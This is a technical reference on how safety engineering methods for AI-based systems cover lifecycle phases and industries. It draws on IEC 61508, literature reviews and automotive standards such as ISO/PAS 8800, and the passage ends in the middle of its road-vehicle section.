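# Safety engineering methods for AI-based systems: which lifecycle phases and industries they cover

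## Safety lifecycles, and what it means for a method to cover them

Safety engineering aims to keep technical systems from injuring people or damaging property and the environment. Developers use its methods to find hazards, build a system that controls them, and show others that the result is safe enough. An AI-based system is one in which at least one function depends on an AI component, usually a model trained on data. Most of safety engineering was developed for machines whose behaviour people specified and programmed by hand. Researchers and standards bodies have since proposed many methods for AI-based systems. These methods differ in how much of a system's lifecycle they cover and in which industries people have tried them.

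### One brake, two safety functions

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses a car with an automatic emergency brake as its running example. A learned model detects vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians from sensor data. A controller then overrides the driver if it predicts a collision that the driver can no longer prevent. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, and this system introduces at least two. The brake may stay off when a child runs into the road, or it may come on at motorway speed with nothing ahead and a lorry close behind.

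Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly or failing in a safe way. It covers an automatic brake, which has to detect and act, but not a crumple zone, which protects people without sensing anything. The *IEC61508 Guide* gives the example of a heat sensor in the windings of an electric motor that cuts the power before the motor overheats.

Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats a system as safe once its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting. For each protective function, such as a brake, engineers then specify what it must do and, separately, how likely it must be to do it, a distinction drawn in an introduction to the subject by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2005). The second requirement is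 expressed as a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 tied to a tolerable rate of dangerous failure.

The grades come from IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard for functional safety. For a function that acts only rarely, SIL 1 permits between one failure in ten demands and one in a hundred. Each higher level lowers both limits by a factor of ten, so SIL 4 permits between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For functions in frequent or constant use, the limits are rates of dangerous failures per hour, from 10⁻⁵ at the upper limit of SIL 1 to 10⁻⁹ at the lower limit of SIL 4.

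Suppose, using invented figures, that once in ten years a driver gets into a situation where only the brake can prevent a crash, and that society tolerates one resulting crash in 2,000 years of driving. The brake may then fail in one demand out of 200, which is SIL 2. False braking is a danger during every hour on the road, so the hourly scale applies to it. If the tolerable rate is one dangerous false stop in 20 million hours (5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour), the function "do not brake without cause" needs SIL 3. The device therefore has to meet two different SILs, and making it brake more readily improves one function at the expense of the other.

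Engineers can estimate such rates for a relay or a sensor from records of parts that wore out. Software does not wear out; it fails because of mistakes in its specification or code. The draft third edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), acknowledges that nobody can, in general, assign a probability to these systematic failures. It still allows developers to claim the target rate if they have met all of the standard's requirements. The integrity level of a piece of software therefore rests largely on how people developed it, and any gap in that process leaves some of the supporting evidence missing.

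Developers present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. This definition follows a British defence standard quoted in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024). For the brake, the top claim might be that the car is acceptably safe on paved roads up to 130 km/h, day and night, without snow. Claims about each hazard support the top claim, and test results and analyses support those claims. The conditions in the top claim are the operational design domain (ODD), which is where engineers design the system to operate. Evidence supports a claim only for the conditions it covers, so evidence from dry roads does not show that the car is safe on ice.

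### The V-model and the IEC 61508 lifecycle

Engineers of safety-critical software have long drawn their process as a V. The left arm runs down from user needs through system requirements and architecture to detailed design, with the code at the bottom. The right arm runs back up through tests of single units, of assembled parts and of the whole system. Each level of testing checks the work at the same height on the left. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the real need. The National Academies explain that this arrangement is meant to catch errors early, because an error in the requirements costs far more to fix once the system exists.

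A safety lifecycle is wider than the V. It is the ordered set of safety activities from first concept to retirement, and the one in IEC 61508 has sixteen phases, which engineers usually sort into three groups:

- Analysis (phases 1 to 5): concept, scope definition, hazard and risk analysis, overall safety requirements, and the allocation of those requirements to particular systems.
- Realisation (phases 6 to 13): planning for operation and maintenance, for validation, and for installation; the system's own safety requirements; building it; other measures that reduce risk; installation and commissioning; validation.
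- Operation (phases 14 to 16): operation, maintenance and repair; modification and retrofit; decommissioning or disposal.

The V falls mostly within the second group. *Back to the Basics 07 Safety Lifecycle IEC 61508*, a primer from the certification company exida, describes the sixteen steps as nominal and notes that developers may use any safety lifecycle.

The IEC has intended IEC 61508 as a parent for other standards since its first edition in 1998. It does not specify which integrity level a given hazard needs, because that takes knowledge of the industry, so industries have set their own rules. Refineries and chemical plants use IEC 61511, nuclear power stations use IEC 61513, and railway software uses IEC 62279. Machinery has IEC 62061, whose definitions the IEC (2021) aligned with those of IEC 61508. Road vehicles have ISO 26262, with its own scale of levels from A to D, and aviation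 grades its software from A to E under DO-178C. A common parent standard makes it easier to move a method between industries, but a developer who moves one from cars to trains still has to restate its hazards, grades and evidence in another vocabulary, for another regulator. In this report, a domain is an industry with its own hazards, regulators and standards.

The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, remains in force. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the new edition's publication date.

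### The machine-learning workflow

People who build learned models follow a different sequence. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divide it into four stages. In data management, developers collect examples, add artificial ones where real ones are scarce or dangerous to obtain, clean and label them, and set some aside for later checks. In model learning, they choose a type of model and a loss function, which measures the model's errors, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. In model verification, they test the trained model on the examples set aside and sometimes prove mathematically that it has particular properties. In model deployment, they integrate the model into the larger system, monitor it, and update it.

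The stages form loops. Developers go back for more data if the model scores badly in training, and return to the data or the training if it fails verification. Any software project involves some iteration, but AI developers normally arrive at a design by experimenting.

The machine-learning sequence differs from the safety lifecycle in two ways that matter more than the loops. It starts with data, after other people have supplied the system requirements, and it ends with a system in operation, with no stage for retirement. A team could complete all four stages carefully without ever asking whom the system might hurt. The word "validation" can also cause confusion. Ashmore and colleagues point out that machine-learning developers use it for frequent checks during training to tune the algorithm, whereas software engineers use it for independent assessment.

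### Three assumptions that learned behaviour breaks

Conventional safety engineering presupposes a complete specification. Rueß and Burton show what one would look like for the brake. Let S be the set of situations known to be safe. The brake EB is safe if

EB(S) ⊆ S,

that is, if it always leaves the car in a safe situation when it starts from one. From this they derive a requirement for the perception model alone:

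for every x in S, perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S).

The right-hand side is the set of all descriptions of the road from which the controller is certain to end up in S. Perception may be wrong, as long as the controller is still certain to end up in S. This requirement is precise, and engineers might be able to write it out for a closed test track.

On a public road, nobody can list S or define a cyclist in terms of pixels. The training data therefore serve as the specification. They fix what the model should do at selected points, and training determines what it does elsewhere. Choosing the points is hard because n yes-or-no features (rain, darkness, a parked van) have 2ⁿ combinations, so twenty features give more than a million. Rueß and Burton describe a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that resulted from four such factors occurring together: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's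 height, and its angle to the car. A test plan could have included each factor without including the combination.

The second assumption is that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and from there to a test. In a neural network the code is generic arithmetic. Processing a single image runs almost every line of it, so the usual measures of test coverage look nearly complete after one test. The model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters, and no identifiable group of them corresponds to "stop for cyclists". The National Academies conclude that inspecting a model's internals cannot reveal gaps in what it has learned.

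A trained network with frozen parameters will normally give the same output for the same input. It is therefore not quite accurate to call learned models non-deterministic, although this is a common description and Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) uses roughly the same one. The difficulty is that engineers cannot infer from a tested input how the network will handle similar inputs. In a well-known case reproduced by the National Academies, a change invisible to the eye caused a correctly recognised school bus to be classified as an ostrich. Rueß and Burton call the missing property resilience: a network is locally ε-resilient at an input x if its output stays the same, or similar, for every x′ closer to x than ε. Requiring an identical output around every possible input would be too strict, because small steps connect any picture to any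 other and the network would have to give the same output for all of them. Engineers therefore have to choose the inputs around which to require resilience, which is again a question of specification.

The third assumption is that behaviour is fixed at release. Even a frozen model can become less safe when its environment changes. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it meets in use, as when an automatic brake trained on images that predate electric scooters encounters one. Existing techniques have difficulty telling whether a new input resembles the training data, so the shift can go unnoticed. If developers respond by retraining the model, they are in effect releasing a new component, and the old test results do not automatically carry over. With online learning, a model continues to learn while the system operates, so its behaviour changes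 without a release at which anyone could repeat the checks. The modification phase of IEC 61508 can accommodate retraining with extra work, but it is much less clear how it could accommodate online learning.

The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate, which is excellent on a standard image-recognition test, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that the most critical subsystems must reach, and judge that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first counts wrong labels per image and the second counts dangerous failures per hour. A camera that delivers 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. At a 5 percent error rate, about 5,400 of them would be mislabeled, but most of these errors would last a fraction of a second and would not affect the brakes. The weaker conclusion that still holds is that the rest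 of the system has to tolerate the learned part's errors.

One established way to do that is to pair the AI component with a conventional safe channel and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers can then develop the monitor and the safe channel by conventional methods and take the AI off the safety-critical path. Rueß and Burton accept this approach but think it suits only a small class of systems. In the braking example, a monitor can block a stop that would endanger the car behind, but it cannot make the car brake for a pedestrian the perception model missed unless it has another way to detect the pedestrian.

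### Eight phases and three depths of coverage

Neither sequence alone is enough to compare methods for AI-based systems, because IEC 61508 has no separate phase for data and the machine-learning workflow has none for hazards or retirement. This reference therefore merges the two sequences into the eight phases in the following table. The merged list does not come from any standard.

| Phase | Typical work for the brake | IEC 61508 phases | Stage in Ashmore and colleagues |
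|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and hazard analysis | State the use and the ODD; find missed and false braking | 1–3 | None |
| Requirements and architecture | Set detection targets; add radar or a monitor | 4, 5, 9, 11 | None (an input) |
| Data | Collect, label and check road scenes | None | Data management |
| Model design and training | Choose and train the network | Part of 10 | Model learning |
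| Verification and validation | Test the model, then the whole car | 7, 13 | Model verification |
| Integration and release | Install the model in the vehicle; approve it for sale | 8, 12 | Model deployment |
| Operation, monitoring and change | Watch for distribution shift; retrain and recheck | 6, 14, 15 | Model deployment |
| Retirement | Withdraw a model from cars still on the road | 16 | None |

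Methods cover phases in varying detail, so the yardstick also has three depths. A phase is *named* if the method lists it as something to do. It is *guided* if the method gives techniques for it and acceptance criteria, meaning some way to tell when the work is good enough. It is *demonstrated* if someone has applied the method in that phase and reported results. A phase with techniques but no acceptance criteria counts only as named. This is strict, but a developer without a pass mark cannot know when to stop testing. Even a weak demonstration counts, such as a trial on a model car, but only for the domain in which it took place.

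An invented method, here called Kestrel, shows how the scoring works. Its authors offer it as a guide to safe camera perception in cars.

| Phase | What Kestrel contains | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Concept and hazard analysis | An instruction to follow the applicable standard | Named |
| Requirements and architecture | A formula that turns speed and braking distance into a minimum detection range and rate | Guided |
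| Data | A minimum number of images for each mix of light and weather; the authors found too little night rain in their own set and collected more | Demonstrated |
| Model design and training | Advice to use good practice | Named |
| Verification and validation | Tests with a pass mark, and the authors' results | Demonstrated |
| Integration and release | Nothing | Not covered |
| Operation, monitoring and change | A reminder to monitor the system | Named |
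| Retirement | Nothing | Not covered |

Kestrel touches six of the eight lifecycle phases, from hazard analysis to operation. It gives usable guidance in three of them and reports results in two, all from road vehicles. Kestrel may still be the best choice available for a team that already has a sound hazard analysis and lacks only a way to judge its data. The scores measure coverage, so a method with a low score can still be very good at what it does.

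### Kind of AI, and the hardware beneath it

Coverage can be partial in two further ways that the eight phases do not show. First, a method may give guidance on a phase for one kind of AI but not for another. Kestrel's data rules are based on counts of labelled images, which suits supervised learning, where every example comes with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, so there may be no labelled set to count, and the safety questions concern the simulator and the reward instead. With large pre-trained models such as GPT, developers start from internet-scale data that they did not collect for the purpose, and the National Academies point out that it becomes harder to describe the range of conditions such a model can handle.

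The draft third edition of IEC 61508 limits its scope in this way, using three AI technology classes that the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains. The draft covers class I software, and it covers class II software when applied together with additional requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III software.

Class III does appear in a note about hardware, the other axis, which says that developers can apply the concept of integrity levels to the hardware that runs AI software of any class. An integrity level for a chip concerns how often the chip fails dangerously, and a chip that never fails can still run a network that misclassifies objects. Hardware can also make a model fail after it has passed its tests. Developers often train and test a model on powerful workstations, then store its parameters at lower precision so that it fits the small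 processor in the product. That step can change some of the outputs, and in a braking system a correct output that arrives half a second late is also a failure. If the Kestrel tests were run on a workstation, their results hold for the model on that machine, and the model still needs to be tested on the car's processor.

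## What literature reviews found about phases and domains

Researchers have proposed so many ways to assure AI-based systems that others now review them. In a systematic literature review, the reviewers set their search terms and selection rules in advance and assess every selected paper using the same questions. Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems*, screened 5,090 publications, kept 329 on assuring the safety of AI-based systems, and rated 144 of these as high quality. Their review is informative about what the techniques do and which kinds of AI they suit, but much less so about industries.

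### The search and its limits

The review searched five databases (ACM, Engineering Village, Scopus, Web of Science and Wiley) on 26 August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. A publication qualified if its title, abstract or keywords contained a safety term such as "hazard analysis" or "safety case", a word such as "method" or "framework", and an AI term. The search had no starting date and excluded preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, because of doubts about their quality.

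The review also used a list of words to exclude papers. "Flood" and "earthquake" removed work on natural disasters, "insurance" and "stock" removed finance, and "drug" removed pharmaceutical research. But "drug" could also remove a paper on an infusion pump whose abstract mentions the drug it delivers. The review may therefore undercount medical devices, though it doesn't give enough information to tell by how much.

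Screening by title, abstract and keywords eliminated 4,112 publications, or 81 percent. The remaining 978 fell into five overlapping groups. In 487 papers, researchers used AI for a safety-critical function, with no sign in the abstract that they had assessed its safety. Only 329 papers dealt with how to assess the safety of AI.

The authors then read the 329 papers in full and scored each from 0 to 6, counting 4 and above as high quality. The score measures how much a paper contributes to the review's aims, so a careful paper on a side issue could score low. One author led every stage and discussed the results with the others. The figure of 144 is best read as the number of papers that four safety engineers found useful.

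Most of the research is recent. The first of the 329 papers dates from 1994, no more than four appeared in any year up to 2015, and 84 appeared in 2021.

### Four groups of techniques

Silva Neto and colleagues found five approaches in this literature: black-box testing, safety envelopes, fail-safe AI, explainable AI combined with white-box analysis, and lifecycle processes. They did not assign the approaches to phases, but their descriptions make it fairly easy to do so.

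Black-box testing belongs to verification and validation. Testers give the system inputs, in simulation or on a track, and check what it does without looking inside the model. Meltz and Guterman ran an unmanned ground vehicle along a 100-metre course with obstacles and found collisions in nearly 1 percent of the scenarios. Testers can also search for dangerous cases directly. Sun and colleagues used a learned model to select tests for automated vehicles. With 99 percent less effort, they covered 90 percent of the safety-critical cases, at 90 percent confidence, and left the other 10 percent undiscovered.

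Better test selection only goes so far, because the required failure rates are so low. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, testers have to bring this chance down to 0.05, which gives

T ≈ 3/λ.

Showing by testing alone that an automatic brake stays within a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous false stops per hour would take 60 million hours of driving without one. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would need more than 16 years to cover those hours, and the developers would have to start again after retraining the model.

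A safety envelope is a conventional limit on what the AI can make the system do. Engineers define it in the requirements and architecture phase, and it takes effect during operation. One example is a monitor that prevents a vehicle from braking to a stop in front of a lorry. Kuutti and colleagues put envelopes around two neural networks that controlled a simulated car. The envelopes prevented the unsafe situations but intervened more often with the smaller, weaker network.

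Lazarus and colleagues used reinforcement learning to set the limits for simulated drones. No drone left its envelope, even in strong wind. But a limit that comes from a learned model needs assurance itself, so developers still face the original problem of assuring a learned model. Machin and colleagues derived their limits from written safety requirements and tested them on a physical robot that worked beside people. Some requirements depended on things the robot could not observe, and the robot still violated some of the others in the tests.

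With fail-safe AI, developers try to build the guarantee into the model or into the architecture around it. The work falls in three phases: requirements and architecture, model design and training, and verification and validation. One common technique is overapproximation. Let R be the set of all states that a network can bring the system into, and S the set of safe states. Computing R exactly usually costs too much, so analysts compute a larger and simpler set R⁺ that contains it. If

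R⁺ ⊆ S,

the system is safe, because R lies inside R⁺. If part of R⁺ falls outside S, the analysis settles nothing, since that part may come from the approximation and not from the network.

Claviere and colleagues applied this to a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses neural networks to take up less storage than the original version. They tested settings with two aircraft on conflicting routes and proved 98.8 percent of them safe. The other 1.2 percent may or may not be safe.

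Another fail-safe design, the simplex architecture, pairs the AI with a monitor and a proven backup controller, so nothing has to be proved about the network. Phan and colleagues tested this in simulations of a ground vehicle and an insulin pump, and both behaved safely. Mehmood and colleagues extended the design so the backup controller could also use AI. For aircraft collision avoidance, their version needed hundreds of gigabytes of tables, and Silva Neto and colleagues doubt that a practical embedded system could hold them.

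Explainable AI techniques let people follow how a model reached its output. In white-box analysis, engineers examine the model's internals for weaknesses. Both are used mainly in model design and verification. Pei and colleagues used a tool called DeepXplore to find unusual inputs on which neural networks failed. The networks' accuracy rose by 3 percent after the developers improved the design.

Some of this work covers the earlier phase of hazard analysis. Salay and colleagues adapted failure modes and effects analysis to a learned lane-changing function. This standard method lists how each part of a system can fail and what would follow. The number of cases grew so quickly that they called for ways to reduce it. Jia and colleagues studied models that help doctors decide when to take a patient off a ventilator, and concluded that explanations contribute to safety but cannot ensure it.

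More recent work suggests that explanations matter most in other phases. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) derives 19 criteria for explanations from driving safety standards and assigns them to seven lifecycle stages. Hazard identification and incident investigation get four criteria each, runtime monitoring gets three, model verification gets two, and model development gets one. If the derivation is right, researchers up to 2022 worked mostly on explanations for the stages where the standards have the fewest requirements for explanations.

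### Lifecycle processes

The fifth approach, a lifecycle process, organises the safety work from requirements into operation. Silva Neto and colleagues report that some researchers consider the V-model insufficient for AI-based systems, and the clearest reason is online learning.

The following table compares eight such processes, based on the descriptions by Silva Neto and colleagues. Seven come from Douthwaite and Kelly, Tarrisse and colleagues, Salay and Czarnecki, Mock and colleagues, Häring and colleagues, Pedroza and Adedjouma, and Pereira and Thomas. Aslansefat and colleagues developed the eighth, SafeML, for classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of several classes.

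| Process | Steps | Operation included | Retirement included | Domain | Case study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douthwaite and Kelly | 5 | Yes, as maintenance | No | General; tried in medicine | Alarm system for intensive care |
| Tarrisse and colleagues | 5 | Yes | Yes, in the same step as operation | General | None |
| Salay and Czarnecki | 4 | Yes, as repeated verification | No | General | None |
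| Mock and colleagues | 12 | Yes, as monitoring and maintenance | No | Road vehicles | None |
| Häring and colleagues | 8 | Yes, including updates | No | General | None |
| Pedroza and Adedjouma | 11 | No, ends at deployment | No | General; tried on a road vehicle | Conceptual design of a driverless shuttle |
| Pereira and Thomas | 5 | No, ends at deployment | No | General; tried in a factory | Self-driving vehicle working near people |
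| SafeML | Not numbered | Yes, as monitoring | No | General | Experimental datasets; later, training data for automated driving |

Six of the eight continue into operation, but only Tarrisse and colleagues mention retirement. They give it half of one step and no techniques, so it counts as named, but not guided or demonstrated. Coverage of the start of the lifecycle is also weak. Douthwaite and Kelly, Salay and Czarnecki, and SafeML all start with data, so someone else must already have identified the hazards. However, Pedroza and Adedjouma include hazards and safety goals, and Pereira and Thomas list hazards for each of their steps.

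The number of steps in a process is a poor guide to its depth. The process from Mock and colleagues has twelve steps, the most in the table, but it recommends no techniques and includes no application. Douthwaite and Kelly applied their five-step process to a 37-variable Bayesian network with about 500 parameters. Such networks link events by probabilities, and Douthwaite and Kelly still wanted a more systematic list of the ways they fail. SafeML comes closest to setting a pass/fail criterion. It uses the statistical distribution of each output class to judge, at a stated level of confidence, whether a classifier is safe.

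These processes overlap most in the data phase, which other researchers have worked on separately in rail, road vehicles and medicine. Boulineau listed the ways labelled data can be faulty and applied the list to a train control system that recognises trackside signals. Gauerhof and colleagues derived requirements for images used in obstacle detection by road vehicles. Subbaswamy and colleagues tested how well a model that predicts sepsis performs when patients differ from those in its training data. All three studies count as demonstrations, but none is a complete process.

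Silva Neto and colleagues also sort the main papers they discuss by outcome. They list 46 with supportive results, six whose authors thought they had not fully reached their goals, and nine with a proposal but no formal proof or practical results. Seven of those nine describe lifecycle processes or frameworks for validation, so the approach that covers the most phases has the least evidence. The first of the review's fifteen themes for future research is a lifecycle process with concrete techniques, and Silva Neto and colleagues later published one, called Safety ArtISt.

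The 46 to six ratio is weak evidence that the methods work, because researchers usually test their own method, often in simulation, and a method that fails may never reach a journal. A study can also count as "supportive" because its test worked as intended, even if the system being tested performed badly. For example, Meltz and Guterman's study is among the 46, although their vehicle kept hitting obstacles.

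### Neural networks and ground vehicles

Of the 144 highly rated papers, 78 (54 percent) deal specifically with neural networks or deep learning, which uses networks of many layers. Adding papers on reinforcement learning brings the total to 89 (62 percent). The share of highly rated papers on reinforcement learning rose especially fast, from under 6 percent in 2019 to over 38 percent in the first eight months of 2022. Only two of the 144 specifically address building safety-critical systems with decision trees, which reach an answer through a readable series of simple questions. At most 65 papers discuss AI or machine learning in terms general enough to apply to such simpler models.

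Silva Neto and colleagues see this as a problem because research concentrates on the models that are hardest to analyse. That focus may also be reasonable. A small decision tree needs less new research because conventional techniques already work fairly well on it, and developers choose neural networks for tasks that they cannot fully specify. Even so, a team that uses a simpler model will find few worked examples and will have to judge for itself which parts of a method written for neural networks apply.

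Two other reviews support the first half of this finding, the dominance of neural networks, better than the second. Wang and Chung (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in safety-critical systems*, selected 92 articles and found that deep neural networks and Bayesian networks were the most widely used techniques. In the sample of Silva Neto and colleagues, all probabilistic models, including Bayesian networks, account for only 9 percent of the highly rated papers. Wang and Chung used fewer search terms than Silva Neto and colleagues, accepted preprints, and included work on reliability and availability as well as safety. Neural networks were prominent in both reviews despite these differences, but Bayesian networks appeared neglected only in the sample of Silva Neto and colleagues.

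Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, distinguish three uses of AI that lifecycle phases don't show: AI that is part of a product, AI that keeps learning while the product runs, and AI that engineers use as a tool during development. They list more than 40 works on neural networks in products but only four on neural networks that learn at runtime, which makes online learning the least explored of the three uses, at least for neural networks. They also report that no structured method for developing AI-based safety-critical systems is generally accepted.

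The São Paulo review covers several industries and criticises earlier reviews for covering only cars or ships, but it does not say how many of its 329 papers belong to each industry. By a rough count of the studies it describes individually, more than twenty concern ground vehicles, about eight concern aircraft, drones or aircraft engines, six concern medicine, and one concerns rail. These are the studies judged most worth discussing, so the proportions may not hold for the full set, but ground vehicles lead by enough that they are probably the largest group there too.

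Individual methods are easier to transfer between industries than one would expect from these numbers. Phan and colleagues used the same simplex architecture for a vehicle and an insulin pump, although they still had to define danger separately for the pump, in terms of blood sugar.

### Reviews that start from the lifecycle

Silva Neto and colleagues sorted papers by technique. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, placed techniques on a V-model, with a focus on autonomous vehicles. They wrote for the people who decide whether to acquire such systems, so they divided the lifecycle into "development" (design and integration), "acquisition" (test and evaluation) and "sustainment" (the transition into use, operation and maintenance).

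Ellis and colleagues cite 26 works under development, 24 under acquisition and 10 under sustainment, and conclude from these counts that most research concerns development. Development leads acquisition by only two works, or by ten without the eight standards and similar documents cited under acquisition. The shortage in sustainment is much clearer. It includes only two groups of techniques: runtime monitoring, which checks a system against its specification while it operates, and resilience engineering, which keeps a system working after a fault. They found little technical work that applied resilience engineering to learned systems.

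The map by Ellis and colleagues has no heading for hazard analysis, data or retirement. The lack of hazard analysis affects a technique the map does include, cost-sensitive learning, in which developers train a model to avoid more harmful mistakes more strongly than less harmful ones. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a car that stops without need, which is probably less harmful than one that hits a pedestrian. On a motorway with a lorry close behind, a needless stop can also kill. Developers therefore need a hazard analysis to identify which mistakes are dangerous, and where, before they can set the relative weights.

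The map can also list a technique that doesn't fully meet the needs of its phase. Under acquisition, Ellis and colleagues include neuron coverage, the percentage of a network's artificial neurons that a set of tests activates. It is modeled on code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run. Later research found neuron coverage insufficient as a measure of testing, but a simple count of techniques would still include it in the total for the verification phase.

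In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) asked which risks researchers address in the design, development, deployment, operation and decommissioning of AI systems. They found 2,666 papers by searching two databases up to 1 November 2023, added 117 by following references from 11 influential works, and kept 383 after reading them. They used the lifecycle stages to choose search terms, but sorted the results into eight types of risk and gave no total for each stage.

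The types of risk do not correspond to lifecycle phases either. The most common type is noise and outliers in the data, and the second most common is lack of monitoring. Many of the papers on lack of monitoring concern privacy or the difficulty of understanding opaque models, so this type cannot be equated with the operation phase. The search terms for decommissioning included words beginning with "eras" and "delet", which also match research on making a trained model forget particular data rather than taking a system out of service.

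The review cannot compare industries because it excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one application. Kasirzadeh explains in Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that the review aimed to see whether published research fits the idea that AI safety means preventing human extinction. It did find relatively little real-world testing of AI in physical systems, which bears on how deeply methods cover a phase. Its sample is much broader than that of Silva Neto and colleagues and only partly overlaps with safety engineering, so this finding is independent support for treating simulated demonstrations with caution.

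### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Several newer reviews and papers deal with operation, the phase in which Ellis and colleagues found least. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (2025), which covers automated driving, adds safety activities to DevOps, the software industry's practice of releasing changes often and using experience from operation to guide the next change. It identifies 11 clusters of challenges. The automatic brake illustrates the basic conflict. If cars start failing to detect electric scooters, car owners need an improved model quickly, but the developer needs time to show that the new model is no worse at detecting bicycles.

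*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) connects operation to the phases before it. Out-of-distribution detection, which recognises inputs that differ from the training data, directly addresses distribution shift. The paper's method begins with requirements for the learned component. Developers then produce two separate datasets and keep one out of training so that verification stays independent. After release, monitoring checks whether the assumptions from the design phase still hold. Each phase produces something that a later phase uses, so this account of the middle and later phases is more connected than those of Mock and colleagues or Häring and colleagues.

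*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reviews assurance that continues after release. It reports combinations of safety cases, runtime monitoring, human review, formal verification and renewed certification in safety-critical industries. One example already in use is the ACR Assess-AI programme, which supports the monitoring of medical imaging AI at several healthcare facilities. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) draws on separate safety arguments for chassis control, perception functions and automated driving, so road vehicles are still well represented in the literature on safety cases.

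The newer work adds coverage of operation but not, so far, of retirement. The seven stages in *Output Type Before Quality* end with incident investigation. The assurance mechanisms in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* go as far as renewed certification, which is for systems that stay in use.

Even in the operation phase, some of the growth has little to do with safety. Many teams monitor a deployed model to see whether its accuracy is falling. A pedestrian detector could stay 99 percent accurate overall while nearly all its errors came to involve cyclists at night, and an accuracy monitor would raise no alarm. A safety monitor has to track the errors that lead to hazards, which requires the results of the hazard analysis.

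Research on monitoring is also split by application. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found that earlier reviews tended to cover one area, such as healthcare, language processing or perception. Only one review included grey literature (technical reports, company blogs and other material outside academic publishing), and it covered only the steps of monitoring.

### What paper counts leave out

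A phase may have few papers because researchers have neglected it, or because engineers already know how to handle it. McDermid and colleagues, and Pereira and Thomas, argue that conventional safety techniques remain useful for AI-based systems. If they are right, a team may carry out a sound hazard analysis with decades-old methods, and the work will not appear in the AI literature. Existing know-how is a less convincing explanation for the low count at retirement. Conventional practice covers dismantling a machine, but it is much less help in withdrawing one model from a million cars that stay on the road, when drivers have come to rely on that model.

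A high paper count is also ambiguous, because a phase may attract many papers by offering well-defined problems and public datasets. Researchers can test an image classifier on a desktop computer in an afternoon, but following a deployed system for ten years requires an industry partner. This difference alone would produce more papers on verification than on operation, regardless of what practitioners need.

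Counts of published papers also miss most of what companies do. A manufacturer has good reason to keep private the design details and test failures in its safety case for a braking system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) got closer to practice, partly by excluding any monitoring approach that practitioners had neither developed nor used. Its search produced 6,860 unique studies. One stage of the selection added 34 studies, 18 of them grey literature. A review limited to peer-reviewed papers, like that of Silva Neto and colleagues, would have missed those 18.

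Such a rule would count against the lifecycle processes in the table, because Silva Neto and colleagues report no use of any of them in a commercial product. It could also count against the best available method if that method is too new to have users. Koopman and Wagner's paper on a framework for validating automated vehicles has no case study, and Silva Neto and colleagues list it among nine papers with no results. Yet it led to UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products.

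## Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

Developers of AI-based road vehicles usually work with several safety standards. Three of these, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A fourth, UL 4600, comes from the US standards body Underwriters Laboratories and applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses UL 4600 for the overall safety case, which draws on work done under the other standards.

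### How the standards divide the work

An emergency brake can fail to stop for a pedestrian because a cable has broken or a software bug has corrupted the camera image. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, covers such malfunctions. The brake can also fail while every part works as designed, for example when low sun makes the pedestrian too faint for the network to recognise. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards of this second kind. They arise from limited performance or gaps in the specification, usually under particular conditions on the road, and from foreseeable misuse by drivers.

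ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that within a single system, the trained network falls under ISO/PAS 8800, but conventional code that prepares its input stays under ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers systems that ISO 21448 does not. Its text, published as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO 21448 doesn't apply to this unit because the unit's safety does not depend on awareness of the surroundings.

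The two older standards decide differently which hazards deserve attention. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate the severity of the harm (S, from 1 to 3), how often the situation occurs (exposure E, 1 to 4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (controllability C, 1 to 3). The official table for combining the ratings amounts to adding them:

S + E + C = 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A.

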